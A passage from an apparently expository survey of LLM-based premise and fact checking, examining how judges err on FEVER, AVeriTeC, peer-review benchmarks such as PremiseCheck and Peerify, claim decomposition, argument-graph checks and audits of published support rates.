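On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss came from the 65 claims that the judge should have left open. With the full collection, it made 51 errors on these claims, and 48 of those errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

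The results with the small collections suggest a reason. For 39 of the 65 claims, these collections contained nothing on the subject, so the packet was plainly irrelevant, and the system was right on 38. For the other 26, they contained sentences that annotators had selected for a closely related claim, and the system was right on only 11. Wikipedia has a page on almost any subject, so with the full collection the judge nearly always received something related.

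Suppose the search for premise 3 finds the date of the neighbouring town's new limit, an article about the town's safety campaign, and a national study in which lower limits saved lives. None of this shows what happened to road deaths in the town. But the passages match the premise in place, topic and direction, and a judge could mistake that match for support. The judge could also fill in the missing fact from what it learned in training. With other premises, it might instead treat a detail's absence from a relevant page as a refutation. The experiment doesn't show how often each of these errors happened, or how many of the 48 verdicts were "supported".

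Some of the 48 may be right, though nobody has checked. The label "not enough information" means that the annotators found no sufficient evidence in Wikipedia, and they could have missed some. Pavlíček and colleagues had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected the results, but the pattern held on the 714 new ones. Among the new claims labelled "not enough information", the system was right on 13 of 72 from FEVER and 54 of 166 from FEVER 2.0.

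Most of the larger models on Demir and Canbaz's legal benchmark also accepted absent details more readily than contradicted ones, although a larger judge might abstain more often.

AVeriTeC's losses had more to do with the search. Of the 99 claims that cite web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the archive, and only six had passages from all of them reach the judge. Across the three test sets, claims with annotated evidence accounted for 90 errors. Evidence was missing in 68 of these, while in 20 the annotated sentences or cited pages had reached the judge. The part of a premise check that fails most often therefore depends on how hard the evidence is to find.

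Searching more did not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues tested procedures that plan follow-up questions and an agent that chooses its own searches. On the 714 new claims, the agent called the model almost nine times per claim and scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

### Right answers without the evidence

In the full collections, retrieving complete evidence for more claims did not raise accuracy on FEVER. Of the 66 FEVER claims with annotated evidence, a keyword search returned all of that evidence for 43, and a search that also used closeness of meaning did so for 54. Yet accuracy on FEVER was 66% with the keyword search and 62% with the other. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be noise, but complete evidence for eleven more claims should have helped. Other passages may have stated the same facts,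 or the model may have already known the answers.

HANS (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known early test of whether models are right for the wrong reason. According to *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026), it showed that a model can score high on NLI benchmarks while relying on shortcuts, such as treating a sentence as entailed because the passage contains all its words. In a constructed example, the passage "The residents were criticised by the council" contains every word of the sentence "The residents criticised the council" but reverses who did what. Later judges have a related word-overlap bias.

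HANS changes the sentences so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer, while a newer kind of test removes the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked judges for a verdict and the sentences it rested on, deleted those sentences, and asked again. They repeated this four times. A judge that relies on the evidence should soon answer "not enough information". In one example, a model's verdict was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence that said so, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

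The table shows the results on FEVER claims labelled supported or refuted. The last two columns give accuracy after the deletions as a share of the original accuracy, so lower is better.

| Judge | Original accuracy | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
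| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The first deletion is a weak test because the untrained judges had cited only 65% to 70% of the annotated sentences, and the rest stayed in the text. Leftover evidence is a weaker explanation for verdicts that stayed the same after four deletions. Deng and colleagues attribute these verdicts to the models' memory. As the evidence was deleted, the untrained Llama model's internal state moved towards its state when it judged a claim with no document.

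Memory may not fully explain the fifth row. Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the data for ordinary fine-tuning contained no cases in which abstaining was right. The model may have learned never to abstain. Either way, the most accurate judge was the one whose verdicts depended least on the evidence, and a test with only supported and refuted claims could not reveal this.

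The last row shows that training can change this. The model was trained on each claim both with and without the evidence, and learned to abstain when the evidence was missing. Its accuracy on FEVER was half a point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims that it had not trained on, its accuracy was almost ten points lower (74.9% against 84.5%).

Altering the evidence is a harsher test than deleting it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on seven models. The researchers first asked each model about each claim several times without any evidence, and counted it as confident about a claim if it always gave the same answer. They then supplied either correct evidence or a version in which GPT-4o had swapped key names or reversed the meaning.

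Correct evidence overturned a confident wrong answer in only 25% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. When given altered evidence, the models kept a confident right answer in 30% to 72% of cases. Sun and colleagues count keeping the right answer as a success because they score whether the verdict on the claim is true, but it is usually a failure for a judge of support. If someone changed the town's report to say that deaths rose from five to nine, the report would no longer support premise 3, even if many other towns had benefited from a lower limit. A model that does well on their test by keeping its answers despite false evidence could therefore be a poor choice for a premise check.

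The models in both studies are small or no longer current, and larger ones may follow the evidence better. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model was clearly better than the smaller ones at accepting correct evidence while resisting false evidence.

*NumPert* (2025) instead edited the numbers in claims and left the evidence unchanged, and the accuracy of even leading systems dropped sharply. Adding a warning about such changes to the prompt recovered part of the loss. Premise 4 is exposed to this kind of error because it includes a two-minute limit.

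### Does the cited text entail the claim?

Dey and Collomosse look at the text that a judge cites for its verdict. A judge can label a claim correctly and cite a passage that doesn't establish it. In one of their cases, the label was right but the cited text gave a different date from the claim. They measure the problem with the "Warranted Supports Proportion", or WSP:

$$\text{WSP} = \frac{\text{“supports” verdicts whose cited text entails the claim}}{\text{all “supports” verdicts}}$$

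An NLI model classifies whether the text entails the claim. If a judge cites nothing that the program can find in the evidence, the verdict counts against it.

Google's Gemma 2 9B had an accuracy of 88.7% on 1,000 FEVER claims but a WSP of only 49.7%. Taken at face value, this means that about half of its "supports" verdicts were based on text that did not support the claim.

But the NLI model that computes WSP is itself a judge, and it makes mistakes. Dey and Collomosse tested it against the human labels of FEVER and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. When it confirmed a "supports" verdict, the verdict was correct 98% of the time. Its refusals to confirm are much less informative, because when models had judged the claim directly, as Gemma had, it confirmed only 58.5% of the correct "supports" verdicts, along with 8.2% of the wrong ones.

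These rates allow a rough correction. On FEVER alone they are 61.6% and 8.1%. If a share $q$ of Gemma's "supports" verdicts was correct and the rates for all three tested models also hold for Gemma, then

$$0.497 = 0.616\,q + 0.081\,(1-q),$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.78. So about 22% of the verdicts would be false support, less than half of what the raw WSP suggests.

The FEVER test also gave the judge only one sentence of evidence, the one the annotators had chosen. When a correct verdict failed the check, the sentence did support the claim, so either the judge had quoted too little of it or the NLI model had missed the connection. An incomplete quotation is still a problem for readers, who may not look up the rest.

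Dey and Collomosse report better agreement for their own method, which collects several quotations and then checks the claim again. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher entailment score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.92 for their method and 0.83 for direct judgement. They also recomputed WSP with MiniCheck and got a similar ranking of systems (rank correlation 0.89). Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with WSP on 86% of 100 verdicts from one model. The comparison with human labels covers only the two sets with clean, single-sentence evidence. On the two sets with retrieved evidence, which are closer to a real premise check, the measure has been checked only against other models.

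### What splitting a claim can cost

A natural way to prevent unsupported verdicts is to split the claim and require evidence for each part. Dey and Collomosse tried a fixed scheme with slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. The model looked for a quotation for each slot that the claim used, and the program combined the results. They also tried splitting claims into as many single facts as they contained. These are the figures for Gemma 2 9B on FEVER:

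| Method | Accuracy | WSP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.7% | 49.7% |
| Fixed slots | 61.1% | 50.5% |
| Fixed slots, then the whole claim again | 78.7% | 59.3% |
| Single facts | 93.3% | 68.1% |

Fixed slots lowered accuracy by 27.6 points, the largest loss in the study. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 23.6 points on the same claims. A short claim has little content to fill six slots, and a fragment such as "in 2021" means almost nothing without the rest of the sentence.

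Slots can also let an unsupported claim pass. For premise 3, the town's report would fill every slot: the place, the lower limit, the fall in deaths and the dates. The causal link has no slot unless the program treats the limit as the answer to "why", and whether the limit caused the fall is the point in dispute. Using several sources makes the problem worse, because one passage may describe the limit in one town while another describes the fall in deaths in a different town. Checking the whole claim again at the end addresses this weakness, and it recovered about half of the lost accuracy in the ten combinations of model and test set where fixed slots had lowered accuracy.

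Splitting claims into single facts was much safer. Across twelve combinations of model and test set, it raised accuracy in six and lowered it in six, with changes from −7.4 to +6.4 points. WSP rose in all twelve. The harm therefore came mostly from forcing claims into a fixed form. Still, splitting into single facts did not reliably improve accuracy, much as Tang and colleagues had found with MiniCheck.

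These mixed results may be partly due to the evidence that each part receives. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and people marked the evidence for each part. Splitting helped substantially only when each part came with its own evidence. When the program repeated the evidence for the whole claim after every part, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. A premise check does the same thing if it searches once for premise 3, splits the premise, and tests every part against the same evidence.

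Akhter and colleagues also studied how errors in the parts affect the overall verdict. Abstaining on a part did much less damage than giving it a confident wrong label. That is a point in favour of strict judges, at least where a later step can account for abstentions.

The best size for a part also depends on the judge. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that different judges were most confident at different sizes, and that confidence closely tracked accuracy. One Llama model with 7 billion parameters did best on claims with two facts and did worse when those claims were split further. Training a program to split claims to suit the judge raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing methods. Someone who replaces the judge in a premise check may therefore also need to change how the check splits premises.

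In ordinary use, the damage from splitting can be small. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages that a model had split. The problems were mostly minor, and in five passages the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the problems hardly changed the scores.

Small shifts in meaning matter more in an argument, where the inference can depend on one word. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim keeps its truth value when a program splits it. Until there is one, it is safest to test the premise in its original wording as well, so that a judge has to find evidence that the lower limit "reduced" deaths, not only that the limit was lowered and deaths fell.

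## Trials on real arguments

Most claims in the experiments above were single sentences written or selected for testing. Real arguments are messier because they leave premises unstated and mix facts with opinions. Researchers have tried premise checks on real arguments mainly in peer reviews, where experts criticise a scientific paper. Peer reviews suit such trials because the source is one known document, the paper itself, and other experts can say whether a criticism describes it correctly.

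### Checking one review comment

PremiseCheck, which Song and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for review comments that misstate what a paper contains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first rewrites a comment as one to six premises. It sees the comment but not the paper, which keeps the cost down. Jev, one of the decision models from the benchmark comparisons, then estimates whether the paper alone could settle each premise. If so, Jev reads the paper and returns the probability that the premise is true according to it. Jev treats the remaining premises as general knowledge and returns the probability that they are true. The lowest of these probabilities becomes the comment's score,

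$$s = \min(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_k),$$

and a low score flags the comment as a likely error.

One reviewer complained that a paper's motivation was unclear. GPT-5.5 turned the comment into two premises, one of which was that the paper does not make its motivation clear. Jev gave this premise a probability of 0.04. That was the lower of the two premise scores, so it became the comment's score. The expert who had labelled the comment also considered it wrong, because the paper does state a motivation. When GPT-5.5 read the paper and judged the whole comment, it gave the criticism a 0.15 probability of being correct. Song and colleagues drew this case from errors that both methods had flagged, so it was fairly easy. The label is still debatable, because a paper can state a motivation without making it clear.

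Taking the lowest score makes sense when a conclusion needs every premise. If four of the resident's premises scored 0.95 and one scored 0.04, the average would be a misleadingly high 0.77. The rule is too harsh when the conclusion doesn't need the failed premise. For example, the resident's case for a lower limit might still hold if only half of the city's serious pedestrian crashes happened on residential streets.

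### How well the scores rank comments

Song and colleagues tested PremiseCheck on ReviewFact, a benchmark they built from three earlier datasets, with 9,267 comments on 217 papers. A comment counts as a factual error if it contains a claim about the paper that the paper does not support, but not if it is merely unimportant or unreasonable.

The results are AUROC scores, which are the AUC from the previous section on a scale from 0 to 100. Here AUROC is the chance that a comment with an error gets a lower score than a correct one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 50. Costs in the table are relative to the cost of having GPT-5.5 read the whole paper for every comment.

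| | Natural language processing (NLP) | Machine learning | Natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 6,466 | 216 | 2,585 |
| Comments with a factual error | 4.8% | 21% | 2.5% |
| AUROC, GPT-5.5 with the whole paper | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| AUROC, PremiseCheck | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| AUROC, Jev on the whole comment | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| Cost of PremiseCheck | 51% | 47% | 47% |

PremiseCheck roughly matches GPT-5.5 at half the cost, but neither ranks comments well. An AUROC of 63 means that when a correct comment is paired with a wrong one, the correct comment is rated more suspicious in 37 of 100 pairs. The data firmly establish the match only for NLP, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +2.3 points. The other two fields have only 46 and 65 errors, so PremiseCheck could be about nine points worse than GPT-5.5 there or several points better.

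Comment length predicts factual errors about as well, since longer comments contain them more often. Song and colleagues combined each comment's length with its PremiseCheck score. In NLP the combination reached 70.2, which was 3.3 points better than length alone, so length alone must have scored about 66.9, more than either system. PremiseCheck adds information beyond length, but a reader who saw only its AUROC could easily overestimate how much.

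The saving depends on checking one comment at a time. When GPT-5.5 judged all the comments in an NLP review in a single call, without reasoning, it reached an AUROC of 67.8 at under 8% of the original cost. A version of PremiseCheck that also handled whole reviews reached 69.0 at 20% of the original cost, and the difference in AUROC was not significant. Someone checking a finished argument against one document could also submit all the premises in one call.

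Taking the lowest score did somewhat better than averaging on an early set of machine-learning premises (61.8 against 59.4). It did worse when the labels also counted unimportant or unreasonable criticisms as errors. On natural-science data labeled this way, PremiseCheck scored 53.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8. A comment can make a fair point despite one false premise, and it can make a poor point even if all its premises are true.

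### Extracting premises or judging them

Jev did much better when given premises one at a time. On 452 premises about machine-learning papers, 33 of them false, its AUROC was 83.8, compared with 81.2 for GPT-5.5. Song and colleagues say human annotators wrote out these premises. That would suggest that extracting premises is the hard part, and that judging them is comparatively easy once a person has stated them.

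The premises come from *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to generate them and had people rate the results. The model read both the reviewer's comment and the paper under review. A logic solver rejected any set of premises from which the reviewer's conclusion did not follow, and an LLM judge rejected any set that misrepresented the reviewer. The model tried again after each rejection, taking about three rounds on average. This feedback raised human ratings of the premises' faithfulness from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5. The annotators then skipped the sets they still found unfaithful. PremiseCheck extracts its premises in one attempt, without the paper, and uses them without filtering them.

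The test therefore shows how well Jev judges clean premises, whoever wrote them. Ryu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' ratings with people's. Agreement between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and people, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near matches, was 0.12 on whole arguments and 0.39 on single premises. People also found whole arguments hard to rate, because they had to decide how much one wrong premise should matter.

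The drop from about 84 to 69 still does not measure the damage done by extraction. Taking the lowest score would cause much of it even if every premise came out perfectly. Suppose that a false premise tends to score as low as the lowest of five true ones. Comparing it with one true premise is then like drawing six random numbers, five of them for the false premise, so the false premise scores lower in 5/6 of cases, or 83%. Now compare a comment that has one false and three true premises with a comment that has four true ones. The first gets 5 + 3 draws and the second gets 4. With $n$ premises per comment and $k$ draws for a false one,

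$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{k+n-1}{k+2n-1} = \frac{5+4-1}{5+8-1} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 67\%.$$

If the scores follow bell curves instead, the result is about 73%. Both figures assume that the scores of different premises are independent. PremiseCheck's 68.7 in machine learning is within that range, so a judge with this accuracy might not do much better there even with flawless extraction.

More direct evidence comes from 164 failures that three annotators traced to the earliest stage that could explain them. False alarms in this sample are correct comments with scores in the lowest tenth, and misses are errors with scores above the median. These are the counts for the two larger fields:

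| Stage at fault | False alarms, NLP | Misses, NLP | False alarms, natural sciences | Misses, natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting premises | 29 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Choosing paper or general knowledge | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Judging premises | 7 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Combining scores | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubtful label | 5 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 14 |

Most of the false alarms in NLP came from extraction, where GPT-5.5 typically added a claim that the reviewer had not made or attached a claim to the wrong object. In one case, the reviewer was apparently describing another paper, and GPT-5.5 changed "paper" to "the paper". Jev then gave two premises a probability of 0.03, which was correct for the premises as written.

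Misses have more to do with judging and with the labels. Judging also causes the largest share of false alarms in the natural sciences. The annotators agreed only moderately on which stage was at fault (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45), so small differences between the counts mean little. Better extraction would help PremiseCheck most by making it flag fewer correct comments, while catching more errors also requires a better judge.

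Using GPT-5.5 instead of Jev to judge the same premises made no difference in NLP (62.7 against 63.0), and the whole pipeline then cost three times as much as having GPT-5.5 judge the comment directly. Using a weaker judge, MiniCheck-7B, lowered AUROC to 54.0, even though it scores within about a point of Jev on LLM-AggreFact. MiniCheck-7B gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of the premises that did not allege an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev. A comment has 3.3 premises on average, and under the lowest-score rule one wrongly rejected premise is enough to flag it.

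Song and colleagues got their largest improvement by asking Jev in eight different ways whether the paper contradicts a premise and averaging the answers, which raised AUROC in NLP from 63.1 to 67.6. Asking in eight ways whether the paper supports the premise brought no gain. Asking about support also penalises premises that the paper never mentions, many of which are harmless in a review. A check that marks premises "verified" can't use the contradiction method, because a premise that the paper doesn't contradict may still have no evidence behind it.

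### Few errors and many false alarms

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the share of flags that are right does. Song and colleagues simulated flagging the most suspicious 5% of the NLP comments, about 323. PremiseCheck's flags were right two to three times as often as random flags would be. Since 4.8% of the comments contain an error, this means about 10% to 14% of the flags were right. Someone checking the flagged comments would find 31 to 47 of the 308 errors and also read more than 270 correct comments.

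GPT-5.5's flags identify errors only slightly more often than random flags would, despite its nearly identical AUROC. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, while flagging uses only the bottom of it.

In the natural sciences, where 2.5% of comments contain an error, flags that were two to three times better than random would be right only 5% to 7.5% of the time. The reader would see 12 to 19 false alarms for each error found. Song and colleagues did not run the simulation for that field. AUROC is higher there than in NLP, but the flags could easily be less useful. The same arithmetic applies to "verified" marks, except that the rare unsupported premises go unnoticed among the ones that pass.

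Each PremiseCheck flag comes with the premise that scored lowest, which gives the reader something specific to check. In one machine-learning review, that premise was that the paper has no summary of its takeaways, but the authors had replied that each experiment section ends with one. Another flag was a false alarm. The reviewer had said that Section 1 does not cite CLIP, an image-and-text model, and the authors agreed and added the citation. A citation in Section 4 had probably misled Jev. A person can settle either case in a minute or two.

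### Strict judges and missing passages

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a more conventional premise check in *Peerify* (September 2026). A small language model splits a review into claims, a search program selects ten passages from the reviewed paper, and a judge returns "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not determined". They ran the check on 800 claims from reviews at two AI conferences and on 500 control claims taken from the reviewed papers. The control claims are all supported by construction, so any other verdict on them is an error.

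OpenAI's o4-mini, the best judge on the control claims, got 90.4% of them right. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues then read 150 of the errors, 30 from each of five judges:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was too strict about a detail | 83 | 55.3% |
| The search missed the supporting passage | 54 | 36.0% |
| The program could not read the judge's reply | 13 | 8.7% |

In the first group, the judge had the right passage but did not accept the claim because the passage didn't restate some detail, such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues call this overly strict. But if support means that the passage establishes everything in the claim, some of these refusals may have been correct because the packets were incomplete. For instance, GPT-5 mini did not confirm a claim that quoted a score of 44.91%, which was correct unless the packet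 contained that figure.

The control claims also can't reveal false support, because a program that always answered "supported" would get every one right. The older Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-5 mini on them mainly because it gave that answer more often. The finding that most errors come from strictness or retrieval therefore applies only to missed support.

Better retrieval would clearly help with the control claims. When o4-mini received exactly the paragraph that a claim came from, its accuracy rose to 98.8%. Giving it the full paper had the opposite effect. On the claims from actual reviews, the full paper brought small gains at best:

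| Claims and source of labels | o4-mini, best search | o4-mini, full paper | GPT-5 mini, best search | GPT-5 mini, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 control claims | 90.4% | 86.6% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| 800 review claims, labels from the paper | 51.4% | 44.2% | 41.7% | 37.9% |
| 800 review claims, labels from the authors' reply | 24.4% | 24.5% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| 300 review claims, labels from people | 25.7% | 26.7% | 29.7% | 31.7% |

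Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning limits the judges more than retrieval does on the harder sets. That is one possible explanation, but the accuracies in the last two rows are suspiciously low. On the 300 human-labelled claims, a program that always answered "partially supported" would score 35.7%, higher than either model.

### Where the reference labels came from

For the last two rows, two models, GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each of the 800 claims by reading the authors' reply to the reviewer. The label was "supported" if the authors agreed with the claim. The judges instead read the paper and decided whether it supported the claim. The two judgments can differ because authors who want their paper accepted may concede part of a criticism out of politeness, or promise a new experiment that the paper does not yet contain.

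The same two models also labelled every claim from the paper itself. These labels match the reply-based ones on 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9%. Given how often each label occurs in the two sets, chance alone would produce

$$\frac{217\cdot 207 + 310\cdot 93 + 189\cdot 141 + 84\cdot 359}{800^2} \approx 20.4\%,$$

so Cohen's kappa is about 0.02. What authors concede in a reply apparently has almost nothing to do with what models find in the paper. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 matches as an especially reliable subset, but about 163 matches would have occurred by chance.

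The two models gave the same label 60% of the time when they read replies and 57% of the time when they read papers, and those labels stood. A person decided only the remaining cases, after seeing both models' labels, and chose a third label in roughly one case in ten. GPT-5 mini was also one of the judges under test, which could have given it an advantage.

Two people then labelled 300 claims independently, with almost perfect agreement (kappa about 0.96). Their labels matched the automated ones on 90.3% of the claims. This check must have used the reply-based labels, although Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues present it in one place as a check of the paper-based labels. Of the 300 automated labels, 117 were "partially supported", and the paper-based set contains only 93 such labels among all 800 claims. The check therefore shows that models can tell how authors responded to a criticism, but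 not how often the paper-based labels are right.

ReviewFact depends less on models. In its NLP part, two experts labelled the comments on each paper and a third settled their disagreements. In the machine-learning part, a model wrote the premises, but three graduate students rated each one. Agreement between the students (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.25 to 0.66 across the five groups.

The natural-science labels combine human and model judgements. They start from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists rated criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Many of the criticisms the scientists rejected were poor judgements rather than factual errors, so Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort them using the scientists' written reasons. GPT-5.5 classed 65 of 178 as factual errors. It had also written PremiseCheck's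 premises and served as the baseline, so a bias towards its own verdicts would have been a problem.

Two members of Song's team repeated the sorting without seeing GPT-5.5's labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with each of them (kappa 0.76 and 0.77) at least as well as they agreed with each other (0.70). When the team rescored PremiseCheck and GPT-5.5 with the human labels, the gap between the two systems ranged from −3.7 to +2.7 points, depending on whose labels they used, and was never significant. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5's labels didn't decide the comparison.

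The check covers only the second of two steps, though. In the first, scientists decided whether each criticism was wrong. Kim and colleagues report that when two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms, they gave the same answer 85.8% of the time. But nearly all their answers were "correct", so they would agree about 80% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.28. Because the benchmark contains so few errors, a handful of disputed ratings could noticeably change a system's score.

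### What an exact check can decide

Some decisions in a premise check don't need a judge. A related task is reviewing argument graphs, which represent each statement as a point and use links to show which statements support or attack others. Developers often have one LLM build such a graph and a second LLM review it. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026), Bąba and Chudziak compared an LLM reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an ordinary program that applies fixed rules.

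Bąba and Chudziak started from 112 short texts for which people had drawn complete graphs, and planted one defect at a time. They removed a required field, gave two items the same identifier, pointed a link at a statement that did not exist, or made statements support each other in a circle. The reviewer checked each of the 404 damaged graphs three times. It caught every duplicate identifier and broken link, and in at least one of the three runs it caught 96% of the missing fields and 97% of the circles. The program caught every defect because Bąba and Chudziak had kept only those it classified correctly.

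The LLM reviewer had more trouble with the undamaged graphs. It objected to the structure of 11 of the 112, although they were correct according to the human annotation. Its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the 112, close to the 7% that Pavlíček and colleagues had measured in fact-checking. Some of the objections arose because the reviewer misread exceptions, which are statements that block an argument when they hold, as support for that argument. The program made no such errors and took about a thousandth of a second per graph, compared with almost three seconds for the reviewer.

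The graphs had only three to ten statements, so the reviewer's detection rate may not hold for long arguments. The reviewer's false objections are a more serious problem in practice. If one LLM builds graphs and another reviews them, the reviewer will send back about one correct graph in ten for repair, and the repair could introduce an error.

Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks first and using an LLM only for what remains. They did not test the solver stage of their proposal. Applied to the resident's argument, the division looks like this:

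| Question | How to decide it |
|---|---|
| Does every link connect two existing premises or conclusions? | Fixed rule |
| Does the argument use its conclusion to support one of its own premises? | Fixed rule |
| Does the quoted sentence occur word for word in the town's report? | Fixed rule |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises as formalized? | Logic solver |
| Do the formalized premises mean what the resident meant? | Judgement |
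| Do the two counts of deaths support "reduced"? | Judgement |
| Is two minutes of driving time worth paying for fewer deaths? | Judgement about values |

An exact check can only enforce a rule that someone has written down. Bąba and Chudziak had Gemini fill in further details of each graph. For some fields they had listed the permitted values, and Gemini always used values from the lists. For the type of reasoning behind each argument, they had only told it informally to use a standard classification, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained types that aren't in that classification. Neither the program nor the LLM reviewer could have caught this, because neither had a list to check against. The developer of a premise check could likewise require every premise to carry one of a few listed types, such as "causal" or "value judgement", and reject anything else automatically. Deciding whether "causal"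 is the right type for a particular premise would still take judgement.

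## Audits of published support rates

In the evaluations described so far, researchers scored a judge against labels. In an audit, they instead run the judge on thousands of unlabelled claims, publish the share it classifies as supported, and have people check a small sample. Even if the sample shows that the judge's verdicts usually match people's, it may still give a poor estimate of the error in the published share.

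### From a balanced sample to a million articles

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They drew 1,000 of them at random and found Wikipedia pages for 567 of the subjects. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged them against the Wikipedia page. On average it called 68.4% of an article's claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% "insufficient", meaning the page did not settle them. Saeed and Razniewski call the first figure the "true rate", although it measures support.

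One person then checked 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, with the judge's verdict in view. The person confirmed 29 of the supported verdicts, 31 of the insufficient ones and 27 of the refuted ones. The person labeled 37 of the 99 claims as supported, four more than the judge had. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the disagreements largely cancel out and that the 68.4% figure is robust.

The near-cancellation depends on the sample's balance. Four claims left the supported group and eight joined it, six of them from the refuted verdicts. Those verdicts make up a third of the sample but only 1.2% of the population. The table applies the person's rates to both:

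| Judge's verdict | Share the person called supported | Supported in the sample | Claims per 1,000 in the population | Supported in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29/33 | 29 | 684 | 601 |
| Insufficient | 2/33 | 2 | 305 | 18 |
| Refuted | 6/33 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | | 37 | about 1,000 | about 620 |

Correcting the verdicts adds four supported claims in the sample but lowers the estimated support rate in the population by about six percentage points, from 68.4% to 62%. This estimate is rough because the person checked only 33 supported verdicts. The 95% interval for the share confirmed runs from 73% to 95%, which would put the corrected rate between about 50% and 67%. The published counts also conflict, because they have the person confirming 27 refuted verdicts but calling only 24 claims refuted in total.

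The correction lowers the support rate, which strengthens Saeed and Razniewski's main argument that GPT-5 mini is less reliable in long articles than its score of about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, would suggest. The published rate of 1.2% for refuted claims is much less secure, because they don't report which labels the person gave to the four rejected "supported" verdicts. If one of the four was "refuted", the corrected rate of refuted claims would rise by about two points, which is more than the published rate itself.

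### The strongest case for an LLM judge

The study of clinical claims by Zhang and colleagues has a better human check. Their judge was the LLM DeepSeek V4 Flash, and each verdict was the majority of three attempts. It judged 7,049 claims that came with at least one genuine quotation from a medical guideline. The share it called fully supported ranged from 33.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. When partial support also counts, eleven of the fourteen models score above 98%, including Kimi K3 at 99.4%, so the lenient measure barely separates most of the models.

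Two annotators labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, which were "fully supported" for 30 claims, "partially supported" for 30 and neither for 10. Their agreement with the judge (kappas of 0.858 and 0.810) was about as high as their agreement with each other (0.853). Both agreed with all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, the kind that would mark a premise "verified". This is good evidence that the judge rarely gave that verdict wrongly, though with only 30 claims the error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

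The annotators were more generous than the judge. One upgraded four of the 30 "partially supported" verdicts to full support, and the other upgraded five. Partial verdicts make up 43% of the total, so upgrading them at those rates would raise the overall strict figure from 55% to between 61% and 63%. The published strict rates are therefore probably too low, unlike LLMpedia's rate, which was probably too high.

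Several features of the task may explain the good agreement:

- The judge reads one sentence and usually one or two short quotations, so it can't overlook evidence deep in a long document.
- A program has already confirmed that each quotation occurs in the guideline.
- The models wrote their claims with the guideline text in front of them, so claims and quotations use much the same vocabulary.
- The usual fault is a missing detail, which a judge can find by comparing two short texts. In one case the claim said to start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the quotation recommended the aspirin without giving a starting time.

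Missing details of this kind account for 87% of the claims that fell short of full support. Only 12 of 3,145 shortfalls involved a claim that presented an association as a cause. The 70 checked cases may not have included any of these, so the high kappas are very weak evidence of how this judge would handle premise 3. The annotators were also two of the study's authors, who would know the intended standard better than outsiders.

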